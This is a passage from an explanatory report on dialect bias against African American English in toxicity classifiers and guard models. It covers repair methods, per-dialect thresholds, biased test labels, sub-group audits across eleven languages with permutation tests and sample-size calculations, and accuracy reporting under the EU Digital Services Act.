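Spliethöver, Menon and Wachsmuth (2024), in *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness*, trained one model to detect both offensiveness and AAE. This method strengthens the internal representation of dialect, which Xia and colleagues had tried to erase. The theory is that a model which recognises "some random-ass bar" as AAE is less likely to take it for obscenity. On AAE posts, the false positive rate for "offensive" fell from 37.2 to 35.4 per cent and the miss rate from 8.2 to 6.2 per cent. Training the model on four related tasks, such as detecting lewdness, instead of dialect detection reduced the false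 positive rate to 33.1 per cent, but adding dialect to those tasks raised it to 35.3 per cent. Some of the benefit may therefore come from learning several tasks and not from learning about dialect.

The table compares the main attempts to remove the penalty. The starting rates differ because the studies used different data and definitions of harm, so the change within each study is more informative than the rates themselves.

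| Repair | What it changes | False positive rate on AAE | Other effects on the test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Xia and colleagues, Founta data) | Internal representation | 20.9% → 17.7% | Accuracy down 0.9 points |
| Keeping hard tweets (Zhou and colleagues) | Choice of examples | 16.8% → 13.7% | F1 up 0.3 points |
| Correcting labels (Zhou and colleagues) | Labels | 16.8% → 12.7% | F1 down 0.7 points |
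| Ensemble (Halevy and colleagues, Founta data) | Verdicts on AAE | 22.9% → 18.3% | AAE miss rate up 1.5 points |
| Learning dialect (Spliethöver and colleagues) | Training task | 37.2% → 35.4% | AAE miss rate down 2 points |

### A separate threshold for each dialect

A platform can also raise the threshold for flagging AAE text without retraining the classifier. Ghimire argues that a shared threshold looks neutral but turns biased scores into discrimination. *A Blended Likelihood Approach for Achieving Fairness Using Naive Bayes* (2026) describes the general method, which sets a threshold for each group to equalise some measure of error.

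If the penalty adds the same amount to every AAE score, separate thresholds remove it completely. In the earlier AUC example, thresholds of 0.75 for AAE and 0.35 for white-aligned English would classify every text correctly.

Usually the scores of harmless and harmful texts overlap. Suppose that a classifier scores 800 harmless and 200 harmful texts in each dialect, with these invented results:

| Dialect | Threshold | Harmless texts flagged | False positive rate | Harmful texts missed | Miss rate |
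|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-aligned | 0.5 | 20 | 2.5% | 40 | 20% |
| AAE | 0.5 | 80 | 10% | 40 | 20% |
| AAE | 0.6 | 48 | 6% | 64 | 32% |
| AAE | 0.7 | 20 | 2.5% | 90 | 45% |

Raising the AAE threshold to 0.7 equalises the false positive rates and prevents 60 harmless AAE texts from being flagged. It also lets through 50 more harmful ones, which raises the AAE miss rate from 20 to 45 per cent while the rate for other texts stays at 20. If AAE speakers are often the targets of abuse written in AAE, the change means that fewer of their harmless texts are flagged but more of the abuse aimed at them gets through.

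Some methods equalise both error rates across groups. One, described in *Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual and Group Fairness* (2018), reverses some of the classifier's decisions at random, with a different probability for each group and verdict. In the example, the platform could match the AAE rates by randomly letting through harmful texts in white-aligned English until it missed 45 per cent of those too. This would equalise the error rates without protecting anyone better. Random reversal also conflicts with the principle of treating similar individuals similarly, which *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) contrasts with equality between groups.

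Baldini and colleagues tested adjustments of this kind on toxicity classifiers, with groups defined by the topics a text mentions. Adjusting BERT's scores cut the gap for religion from 0.18 to 0.08. In one case, they halved a gap while reducing accuracy by about 2 per cent. The adjustment took minutes on an ordinary laptop. But the gap for texts about LGBTQ people was still 0.15 afterwards. A text's topic is also easier to identify than its dialect.

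### Inference, imitation and the law

Separate thresholds and ensembles require identifying the dialect of every new post. The other methods use dialect only in training, so they avoid most of the objections below.

The first objection is that dialect detectors make too many mistakes. Spliethöver and colleagues built one that was better than Blodgett and colleagues' model. It found 74 per cent of AAE tweets and wrongly marked 19 per cent of the others. In their full test data, 2 per cent of tweets were labelled AAE. With that mix, the share of tweets marked AAE that really are AAE is

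(0.02 × 0.74) ÷ (0.02 × 0.74 + 0.98 × 0.19) ≈ 0.07

A more lenient threshold for posts detected as African American English (AAE) would apply mostly to people who weren't writing AAE, and some of their abuse would go unflagged. A stricter dialect detector would mislabel fewer of their posts as AAE but leave more AAE speakers under the old threshold.

In *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019) proved that, under certain conditions, equalising error rates reduces bias even when the information about groups is imperfect. In their experiments, it usually reduced bias without adding errors. Dialect may be a difficult case for this method, because the same word can raise both the dialect score and the toxicity score.

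Abusers could also imitate AAE to get more lenient treatment. In Halevy and colleagues' results, the general classifier flagged a tweet in mock dialect that sneers at "coloreds", but the dialect model classified it as AAE and the specialised classifier did not flag it. The same happened to a tweet telling Haitians to kill themselves. The researchers suspect that the specialised classifier's training data contained too few attacks on Black people. They note that a dialect cut-off of 0.8 would have kept both tweets out of the AAE group. Better training data would also help, because the ensemble uses a second classifier to check the content of AAE tweets, whereas simply raising the threshold for flagging them would add no such check.

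The legal objection to separate thresholds is that they treat people differently by race. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars American employers from using different cut-off scores for different races on employment tests. That rule doesn't cover social media posts, and dialect is a poor guide to race, so the comparison is only suggestive. Supporters of separate thresholds can reply that a shared threshold also treats people unequally if it produces more errors for one group. Halevy and colleagues measure this inequality with another idea from employment testing, under which the ratio between two groups' outcomes should lie between 0.8 and 1.2. Their own ensemble's ratio is 2.78. A platform worried about the law could prefer repairs made during training, which apply the same rule to every post.

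### When the test labels are biased

In nearly all these studies, a classifier that stops labelling harmless AAE as harmful will appear to make more errors if annotators made the same mistake in the test data.

*Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) models this kind of bias by flipping some of one group's labels at random. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 AAE tweets are harmless and 200 are harmful, and that annotators label all 200 harmful tweets and 160 of the harmless ones toxic. Classifier A repeats the annotators' labels, Classifier B labels every tweet correctly, and Classifier C flags a random half of the tweets that A flags.

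| Classifier | Accuracy on annotators' labels | True accuracy | Miss rate on annotators' labels | True miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 84% | 100% | 44% | 0% |
| C | 82% | 82% | 50% | 50% |

When accuracy is measured against the annotators' labels, the perfect classifier scores much lower than A and barely higher than C, which misses half of the abuse. A developer who chose the classifier with the highest measured accuracy would keep the dialect penalty, but one who took any drop in accuracy as a sign of fairness might choose C.

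There is evidence of this effect outside toxicity detection. *ABCFair* (2024) compares methods on a dataset of school performance that has both biased and unbiased labels. Fairer models were less accurate on the biased labels but more accurate on the unbiased ones. *How to be fair?* (2024) summarises earlier experiments by Wick and colleagues with a similar result.

Zhou and colleagues warn that their F1 scores are not fully reliable. The small drop after they corrected the labels could mean that the classifier had stopped repeating annotators' mistakes, was missing more abuse, or both.

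Halevy and colleagues go further and treat a higher miss rate on AAE as possible evidence that a model has unlearned bias. They examined 17 AAE tweets on which their ensemble disagreed with the labels, and blamed the labels for six of the disagreements. Five of the six were tweets that annotators had called toxic and the researchers thought harmless, such as "yall trash but cold". This supports their interpretation for some of the errors, but the researchers agreed that three of the other missed tweets were toxic. A higher miss rate therefore can't be counted as progress without reading the tweets.

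The usual tests that avoid relying on biased labels can detect over-flagging, but they cannot show how much abuse a repaired classifier misses. Xia and colleagues, for example, assumed that 20,000 tweets were harmless, and Zhou and colleagues compared flag rates by race.

### Repairs since 2025

Newer work has had more success with synthetic text. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, repaired a filter that screens requests to image generators. They used GPT-5.4 to rewrite 4,616 requests in five English dialects, including AAE, and kept each request's original label. They then varied the share of dialect requests in the training data while keeping its size fixed.

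When the training data contained no dialect, false positive rates in the dialects differed from the rate in standard English by an average of 11.5 percentage points. When dialect made up 0.5 per cent of the data, the average difference was 5.2 points, or 3.0 if every training batch contained equal numbers of examples from each dialect and label. A more elaborate method, which concentrates on whichever group has the most errors, reduced it to 2.9 points. When dialect made up 1 per cent, the difference was at most about 0.1 points with every method.

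If these results apply to real posts, a classifier needs very few dialect examples, as long as they are labelled correctly. The 2017 collection had plenty of AAE, but nearly all of it was labelled harmful. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reached a compatible result in experiments on other kinds of data, where biased labels damaged fairness much more than a shortage of examples did.

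However, the test was probably too easy. The same language model wrote the dialect requests for both training and testing, and no native speakers checked them. The harmful requests came from a safety benchmark and the harmless ones from photo captions, so the filter may have learned to tell the two sources apart. Its accuracy was close to 100 per cent in most conditions, far higher than classifiers achieve on tweets.

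Attempts to reduce dialect bias in language models have had mixed results, and neither of the two described here measured toxicity judgements. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) adjusted six models' internal activity while they ran, which reduced their preference for standard English over AAE by 7 to 21 per cent. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) trained models to judge writers alike whichever dialect they used. The bias shrank for half of the traits tested but grew for several others, including intelligence. A developer of a guard model would need to check that such a change didn't also make the model miss abuse.

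*AfriGuard* (2026) presents a guard model trained and tested on a new dataset of requests in ten African languages and English. The work aims to improve moderation in neglected languages, so its results can't show whether a model still penalises AAE.

Annotators who relabel AAE need to understand it. *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024) relabelled toxic-language data using written criteria. One annotator who worked without the criteria rated their confidence at 2 out of 5 and found much of the AAE hard to understand. Two who had five hours of training with the criteria rated theirs at 4.5 and 4. One of these two had studied AAE before but wasn't a native speaker. Greater confidence doesn't prove that the new labels are more accurate.

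## Sub-group audits, with an example in eleven languages

Stopping a classifier from over-flagging a dialect may leave that dialect's speakers more exposed to abuse without changing the classifier's average accuracy. Developers can check for this with a sub-group audit, which reports a classifier's errors separately for each group, dialect or language.

Only 20 of 56 studies of hate speech detection published between 2017 and 2025 (35.7 per cent) fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias, according to a review by Iftikhar and Ayyasamy, summarised by Vergani in *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (2026). Studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely to do so as earlier ones. Only 17 of the 56 fully addressed implicit hate, which classifiers often miss. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends making fairness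 audits routine and publishing error rates for each demographic group.

### Steps of an audit

Sabadin and colleagues propose a protocol for comparing languages and dialects. In outline, an auditor should:

1. Choose the groups, including the dialect and script to test for each.
2. Have members of each community write the test cases, or at least check them.
3. Pair each harmful case with a harmless one in similar words.
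4. Include harmful cases that contain no slurs, profanity or insults, and cases that mix languages or scripts if the community does.
5. Run the classifier at a stated threshold and report each group's false positive rate and miss rate, with an interval and the number of cases.
6. Report how well the classifier ranks harmful cases above harmless ones, which doesn't depend on the threshold.
7. State who labelled the cases, how they relate to the community and how they settled disagreements.
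8. Keep the cases out of training data and replace them regularly, because harmful vocabulary changes.

The pairs in step 3 show whether a classifier is relying only on a single word. In the original HateCheck, for example, "We fought hard for queer rights" is harmless and "That's only natural for a queer like you" is hateful. A classifier that relies only on the word "queer" gives both sentences the same label, so it must get one of them wrong.

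In some pairs, even the full text is identical. "Don't tell your mum about our chats" is a warning sign when an unknown adult sends it to a child, but not when an older sibling sends it while planning a surprise present. Sabadin and colleagues know of no public dataset with such pairs for grooming, coercion or scams. As with the n-word, a fair test would have to include who is speaking in the classifier's input.

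### Cases written by native speakers

Test cases translated from English don't read the way people speak. For *Multilingual HateCheck*, Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues (2022) asked a native speaker of each of ten languages to write the cases, using the English HateCheck only as a starting point. The writers adapted the idioms, the slurs and the groups under attack. The Hindi cases, for example, include hatred of lower-caste people and of people from north-east India. The suite has 36,582 cases, 88.6 per cent of them generated from templates.

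Röttger and colleagues used the suite to test a classifier they had trained on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets. It had done well on held-out tweets in those languages, with F1 scores between 73 and 85. On the suite's cases, it correctly passed 81 per cent of positive statements about social groups in Italian but only 40 per cent in Hindi. It labelled about 90 per cent of one kind of Arabic counter-speech as hateful, and it missed 57 per cent of the Spanish cases that attacked people with slurs. The usual test had not revealed that the classifier flagged too much harmless speech in some languages and missed too many attacks in another.

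The suite leaves out reclaimed slurs, on the grounds that most of the ten languages have no direct equivalents. But the Oversight Board's cases include reclaimed words in Arabic and Brazilian Portuguese, so an audit with this suite would miss a known kind of over-flagging. The suite also covers only one variety of each language. Its Arabic is Egyptian, so a good result for "Arabic" would be weak evidence that a classifier handles Palestinian or Maghrebi Arabic well.

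The suite's Hindi is written in Latin letters, as people often write it online, rather than Devanagari, the standard script. Many Hindi speakers also mix English into their Hindi. *HateCheckHIn* (2022), a separate suite for Hindi, adds six kinds of multilingual test, and every model tested did very poorly on them.

For many languages, the first difficulty is finding annotators. For *AfriHate*, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) collected tweets in 15 African languages, including Hausa, Amharic, Swahili and Yorùbá. Sites such as Mechanical Turk and Prolific had no suitable workers, so the team recruited and trained native speakers and had another native speaker check quality in each language. Even choosing search terms required local knowledge. "Aboki" means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south, so a keyword filter would either silence people using it harmlessly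 in the north or miss insults in the south.

Agreement between the annotators ranged from a kappa of 0.46 for Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 for Kinyarwanda and Zulu. This version of kappa assumes that chance agreement among three labels is one in three, so the annotators agreed roughly 64 to 87 per cent of the time. The range is partly due to how the team chose the tweets. For several languages, including Kinyarwanda and Zulu, people first picked out tweets that were likely to be abusive, which probably left fewer difficult cases.

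Muhammad and colleagues' best model, trained on all 15 languages, had an average F1 of 78, but scores ranged from 63 for Algerian Arabic to 91 for Swahili. The average for a single language can also mislead. In a single run on Yorùbá, the model had an F1 of 84 for abusive tweets and 82 for neutral ones, but only 12 for hateful ones, which were rare in the data. Muhammad and colleagues say nobody should use models built on their data to remove posts automatically, because the risk of false positives is high. They want native or near-native speakers to review the models' decisions.

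### Five systems in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues tested their protocol on English, using HateCheck, and on the ten languages of Multilingual HateCheck. All three researchers have a stake in the subject. Sabadin and Harding are founders of Tuteliq, which develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour online, and Kingston advises it. They argue that classifiers should judge what a message does and not which words it contains, and some of Tuteliq's systems take this approach. They did not test any Tuteliq product, and they published their code and the result for every case, so others can check the figures.

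They tested five open systems:

- HurtLex, a list of offensive words that its makers translated semi-automatically from an Italian source
- a multilingual toxicity classifier with a threshold of 0.5
- two versions of the guard model Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a rough measure of its size)
- PolyGuard, a guard model with 7 billion parameters, trained to moderate text in 17 languages

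One set contained harmless cases that resembled hate, including neutral mentions of social groups, counter-speech, friendly profanity and, in English only, reclaimed slurs. The other contained implicit hate, without slurs or insults. The table gives the results for English and the two languages in which the guard models did worst.

| System | Harmless flagged, English | Harmless flagged, Arabic | Harmless flagged, Hindi | Hate missed, English | Hate missed, Arabic | Hate missed, Hindi |
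|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7% | 4.3% | 0.0% | 60.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 43.9% | 57.7% | 42.1% | 51.7% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion | 41.3% | 43.4% | 22.7% | 15.0% | 49.7% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 26.2% | 28.7% | 19.9% | 8.6% | 63.4% | 77.1% |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 69.0% | 56.7% | 0.7% | 15.9% | 40.0% |

Romanised Hindi shows why an audit needs both false positive and false negative rates. The word list has its Hindi entries in Devanagari, so it matched nothing in Latin script and had a false positive rate of zero. All three guard models flagged fewer harmless cases in Hindi than in any other language, but they also missed more hate. An auditor who reported only false positives would conclude that the models treated Hindi speakers best.

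In languages where the word list matched more words, it flagged more harmless speech but missed less hate. Across the eleven languages, the rank correlation between these two error rates was −0.91. In Arabic, by contrast, PolyGuard had its highest rate of flagged harmless cases and its second-highest rate of missed hate, so a different threshold couldn't fix both.

The researchers used the guard models outside their intended task. The models were built to classify requests to chatbots under a broad safety policy, and a sentence that quotes hate to condemn it might reasonably count as sensitive under such a policy. The results also depend on what counts as a flag. Qwen3Guard labels text "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", and the researchers counted only "unsafe". If they had also counted "controversial", the smaller model would have flagged 78 to 85 per cent of harmless cases in ten of the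 languages. The rates in the table therefore don't predict how these models would perform on a social media site. The comparison between languages is more informative because each model had the same task in every language, though the cases are not translations of one another and may be harder in some languages.

### Comparison with native speakers

To allow for differences in difficulty, Sabadin and colleagues compared the systems with the native speakers who had checked the cases when the suites were built. The speakers had given yes-or-no answers and most of the systems gave scores, but AUC puts both on a common scale. For yes-or-no answers, with ties counted as half, AUC equals balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentages of hateful and harmless cases classified correctly. In English, the word list flagged 39.3 per cent of the implicit hate and correctly passed 47.3 per cent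 of the harmless cases, so its balanced accuracy was 43.3 per cent, slightly worse than guessing.

| Judge | English | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| PolyGuard | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Individual native speakers | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

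Five systems in eleven languages make 55 pairs. In 51 of them, the system was reliably worse than an individual native speaker, by 6 to 55 points. Three of the four exceptions were the guard models in French, where the annotators had labelled 55 per cent of the harmless cases hateful. Sabadin and colleagues take this to mean that the French cases are contested. Röttger and colleagues had reviewed the disagreements across all ten languages and attributed most of them to annotators who didn't follow the instructions. Under either explanation, matching the French annotators is weak evidence that a guard model classifies French well.

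The English standard is unusually high because HateCheck kept only cases on which most annotators agreed with the intended label. The systems still fell short in 46 of the 50 non-English pairs. The native speakers also had a written definition of hate speech, which the systems lacked, so part of the difference may come from the instructions rather than understanding.

Larger guard models did much better in nine of the eleven languages, where the average AUC rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for both the 8-billion-parameter version and PolyGuard. AUC hardly changed in Arabic and romanised Hindi, so the gap between the best and worst languages grew from 0.20 for the small model to 0.29 and 0.33 for the larger ones.

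The training data may explain this result. Developers of multilingual guard models rely heavily on machine translations of English safety data. These translations would normally be in Devanagari for Hindi and formal standard Arabic for Arabic, whereas the test cases use Hindi in Latin script and Egyptian Arabic. PolyGuard's developers say it covers Hindi and Arabic, but it may have learned different varieties from those in the test. Testing the same cases in Devanagari and standard Arabic would show whether it did. If scores rose sharply, the weakness would be in a dialect and a script, and a single score per language could hide it.

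These are fairly small open models from 2025, so the result may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

### How large a gap chance can produce

An audit that ranks groups will always put one of them last, even if the classifier treats them all alike. Suppose ten groups have the same true error rate of 10 per cent and the auditor tests 100 cases from each. By chance, some groups will show 6 or 7 errors and others 13 or 14. Sabadin and colleagues simulated this and found an average gap of 9.2 percentage points between the best and worst groups.

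A short calculation gives nearly the same answer. The standard error of each group's measured rate is

√(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 100) = 0.03

or 3 points. In ten random draws from a bell curve, the highest is on average about 3.08 standard errors above the lowest, and 3 × 3.08 is about 9.2. More groups make the gap larger, and more cases make it smaller. With 20 groups of 100 cases it is 11.1 points, and with ten groups of 400 it is 4.6.

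A permutation test compares the observed gap with what chance would produce:

1. Measure the gap between the best and worst groups.
2. Pool the results of all the groups, shuffle them and deal them out again, so that each group has as many cases as before.
3. Measure the gap in the shuffled data, where only chance can separate the groups.
4. Repeat this thousands of times.

The average gap across the shuffles is the gap to expect if the classifier treats the groups equally. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one.

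If a classifier misreads "I hate all [group]", it will probably do so whichever group fills the blank, so seven versions of the sentence are not seven independent tests. Sabadin and colleagues therefore shuffled whole templates 5,000 times. For the guard models' false positives, the gap in the table excludes Hindi for the small model and includes it for the others.

| System | Error | Observed gap | Gap expected by chance | p-value |
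|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Harmless flagged | 52.7 | 8.5 | below 0.001 |
| | Hate missed | 45.7 | 19.7 | below 0.001 |
| Toxicity classifier | Harmless flagged | 22.6 | 10.1 | below 0.001 |
| | Hate missed | 35.7 | 23.3 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion | Harmless flagged | 9.9 | 11.6 | 0.70 |
| | Hate missed | 57.1 | 22.7 | below 0.001 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | Harmless flagged | 11.2 | 11.6 | 0.52 |
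| | Hate missed | 68.6 | 23.5 | below 0.001 |
| PolyGuard | Harmless flagged | 12.3 | 12.6 | 0.50 |
| | Hate missed | 39.3 | 12.7 | below 0.001 |

The guard models clearly protect some languages less than others, but the evidence that they over-flag some languages more is much weaker. Sabadin and colleagues describe PolyGuard as silencing Arabic speakers most and protecting them least among the languages other than Hindi. The permutation test supports the claim about protection. But PolyGuard's false positives vary across languages no more than they would by chance, so its high figure for Arabic could be luck.

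Bootstrapping works badly as an alternative way to put an interval around the best-to-worst gap. It means drawing new samples from the existing cases, with repeats, and measuring the gap in each. The gap can't be negative, so noise pushes it upwards, and in the simulations the interval never included zero when the true gap was zero. When the true gap was 10 points, intervals that should have contained it 95 per cent of the time did so only 64 to 76 per cent of the time.

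Intervals for each group's own error rate are more reliable. Sabadin and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which for an observed rate p in n cases is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. PolyGuard missed one of 140 English cases of implicit hate, or 0.7 per cent. The textbook interval would run from −0.7 to 2.1 per cent, which includes impossible values. The Wilson interval runs from 0.1 to 3.9 per cent.

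### How many cases an audit needs

Sabadin and colleagues calculate that about 200 cases per group give an 80 per cent chance of detecting one group with an error rate of 20 per cent when the others have 10. With ten groups of that size, chance alone would produce a gap of more than roughly 10 points between the highest and lowest measured error rates only one time in 20. The worst-served group would have a measured rate of about 20 per cent and the lowest of the others about 7, a gap of 13 points, which is usually large enough to distinguish from chance. With 100 cases per group, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 14 points one time in 20. The real difference would produce a gap only slightly larger than that, so the audit would miss the problem almost half the time.

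Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800 cases per group, because halving the difference requires four times as many cases. These numbers apply separately to harmless and harmful cases, so an audit of ten dialects with 200 of each per dialect would need 4,000 cases.

By this standard, the eleven-language example had too few cases of implicit hate. Each language had 138 to 145, made from only about 20 templates. Reusing templates made the gap expected by chance about 1.7 times as large as it would be with independent cases. Chance gaps shrink with the square root of the number of cases, so each language's cases were equivalent to only about 50 independent ones (1 ÷ 1.7² ≈ 0.35 of the total). The gaps in missed hate were large enough to detect anyway, but a 10-point disadvantage for one language could easily have gone unnoticed.

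### Accuracy figures under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act requires accuracy figures for each official EU language, and these figures are a basic sub-group audit. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, note that the official templates now require figures for accuracy, precision and recall, as well as the method of calculation. The first reports on the new templates were due in late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

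*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the reports of eight large platforms. Only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official languages. X covered seven. LinkedIn covered 22 according to one passage, but reported by country according to another. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country, and Pinterest gave neither breakdown.

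The figures are hard to interpret. Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00, a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.52, so its systems missed nearly half of the violations despite their near-perfect accuracy. This can happen when violations are rare. If 1,000 posts in a million broke the rules, a system with Facebook's precision and recall would miss 480 of them and wrongly remove about 22 other posts, but its accuracy would still be 99.95 per cent. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, had already warned that simple accuracy doesn't suit such unbalanced data. YouTube reported a recall of 0.0015 for users' posts and 0.9996 for advertisements, which suggests that the two numbers measure different things.

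Recall gives information about under-protection, but precision is a poor substitute for the false positive rate because it also depends on how common violations are. For example, a classifier might catch half the harmful posts and flag one in 1,000 harmless posts in each of two languages. If 1 per cent of posts in the first language are harmful, precision is 83 per cent. If 0.1 per cent are harmful in the second, precision is 33 per cent, even though harmless posts are equally likely to be flagged in both.

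Platforms can also choose what they count as an error. Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, point out that neither the Act nor the templates define the basis for "accuracy". A platform could have people review a random sample of decisions, or it could count every removal that no appeal overturned as correct. The second method overstates accuracy most for groups whose members seldom appeal. Suppose a tenth of removals are wrong in each of two dialects. If speakers of the first get 40 per cent of those mistakes reversed and speakers of the second get 5 per cent, the reported accuracy will be 96 per cent for the first dialect and 99.5 per cent for the second.

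Appeals are more useful as a minimum. If R removals were reversed on appeal and a share ε of those reversals did not correct real errors, the number of wrongful removals F satisfies

F ≥ (1 − ε) × R

In Agarwal and colleagues' example, a platform promises an error rate of at most 3 per cent, makes a million removals and reverses 47,000 of them. It has broken its promise unless more than 36 per cent of the reversals were unjustified. This check needs no sample and no assumption about who appeals, but it does need a target set in advance, which the Act doesn't require. Agarwal and colleagues warn against using the check as evidence that a platform doesn't discriminate, and note that it gives less protection to people who appeal less.

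### Risk assessments, auditors and researchers

The Act also requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services pose to fundamental rights, including the right not to be discriminated against. Platforms must consider their moderation systems and differences between languages, but the Act doesn't require error rates for each language or dialect. Sabadin and colleagues want regulators to require performance figures by language in these assessments.

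An independent auditor must then check each platform's compliance at least once a year, at the platform's expense and with access to its data. Zornetta (2026) considers these audits one of the Act's most significant innovations, because critics have long seen transparency reports as public relations. But nothing in the Act obliges the auditor to compare dialects. An auditor can confirm that a platform published a recall figure for Portuguese without testing whether its classifier misreads Brazilian Portuguese.

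Other outsiders have less access. Platforms must send a record of each moderation decision to a public database, and Trujillo and colleagues collected 630 million of these from the second half of 2025. The records contain details such as the grounds for a decision and whether it was automated, but not the post itself. The details can also be unreliable. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports, yet marked none of their decisions in the database as fully automated. *From Reports to Reality* (2025) compares Instagram's records, transparency reports and risk assessments to find such contradictions. These reveal problems with the reporting, but not whether a removed post was harmless. The DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* points out that finding a system's mistakes requires human judgement, which a count of its actions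 can't replace.

Approved researchers can ask for a platform's internal data to study risks in the EU. In principle, they could request the random sample of removed posts needed to measure wrongful removals, though Trujillo and colleagues cite earlier work that found substantial barriers to access. This route is even more limited for AAE because most of its speakers live in the United States, outside the Act's scope, and any of their posts included in the European figures would be averaged into a single number for English.
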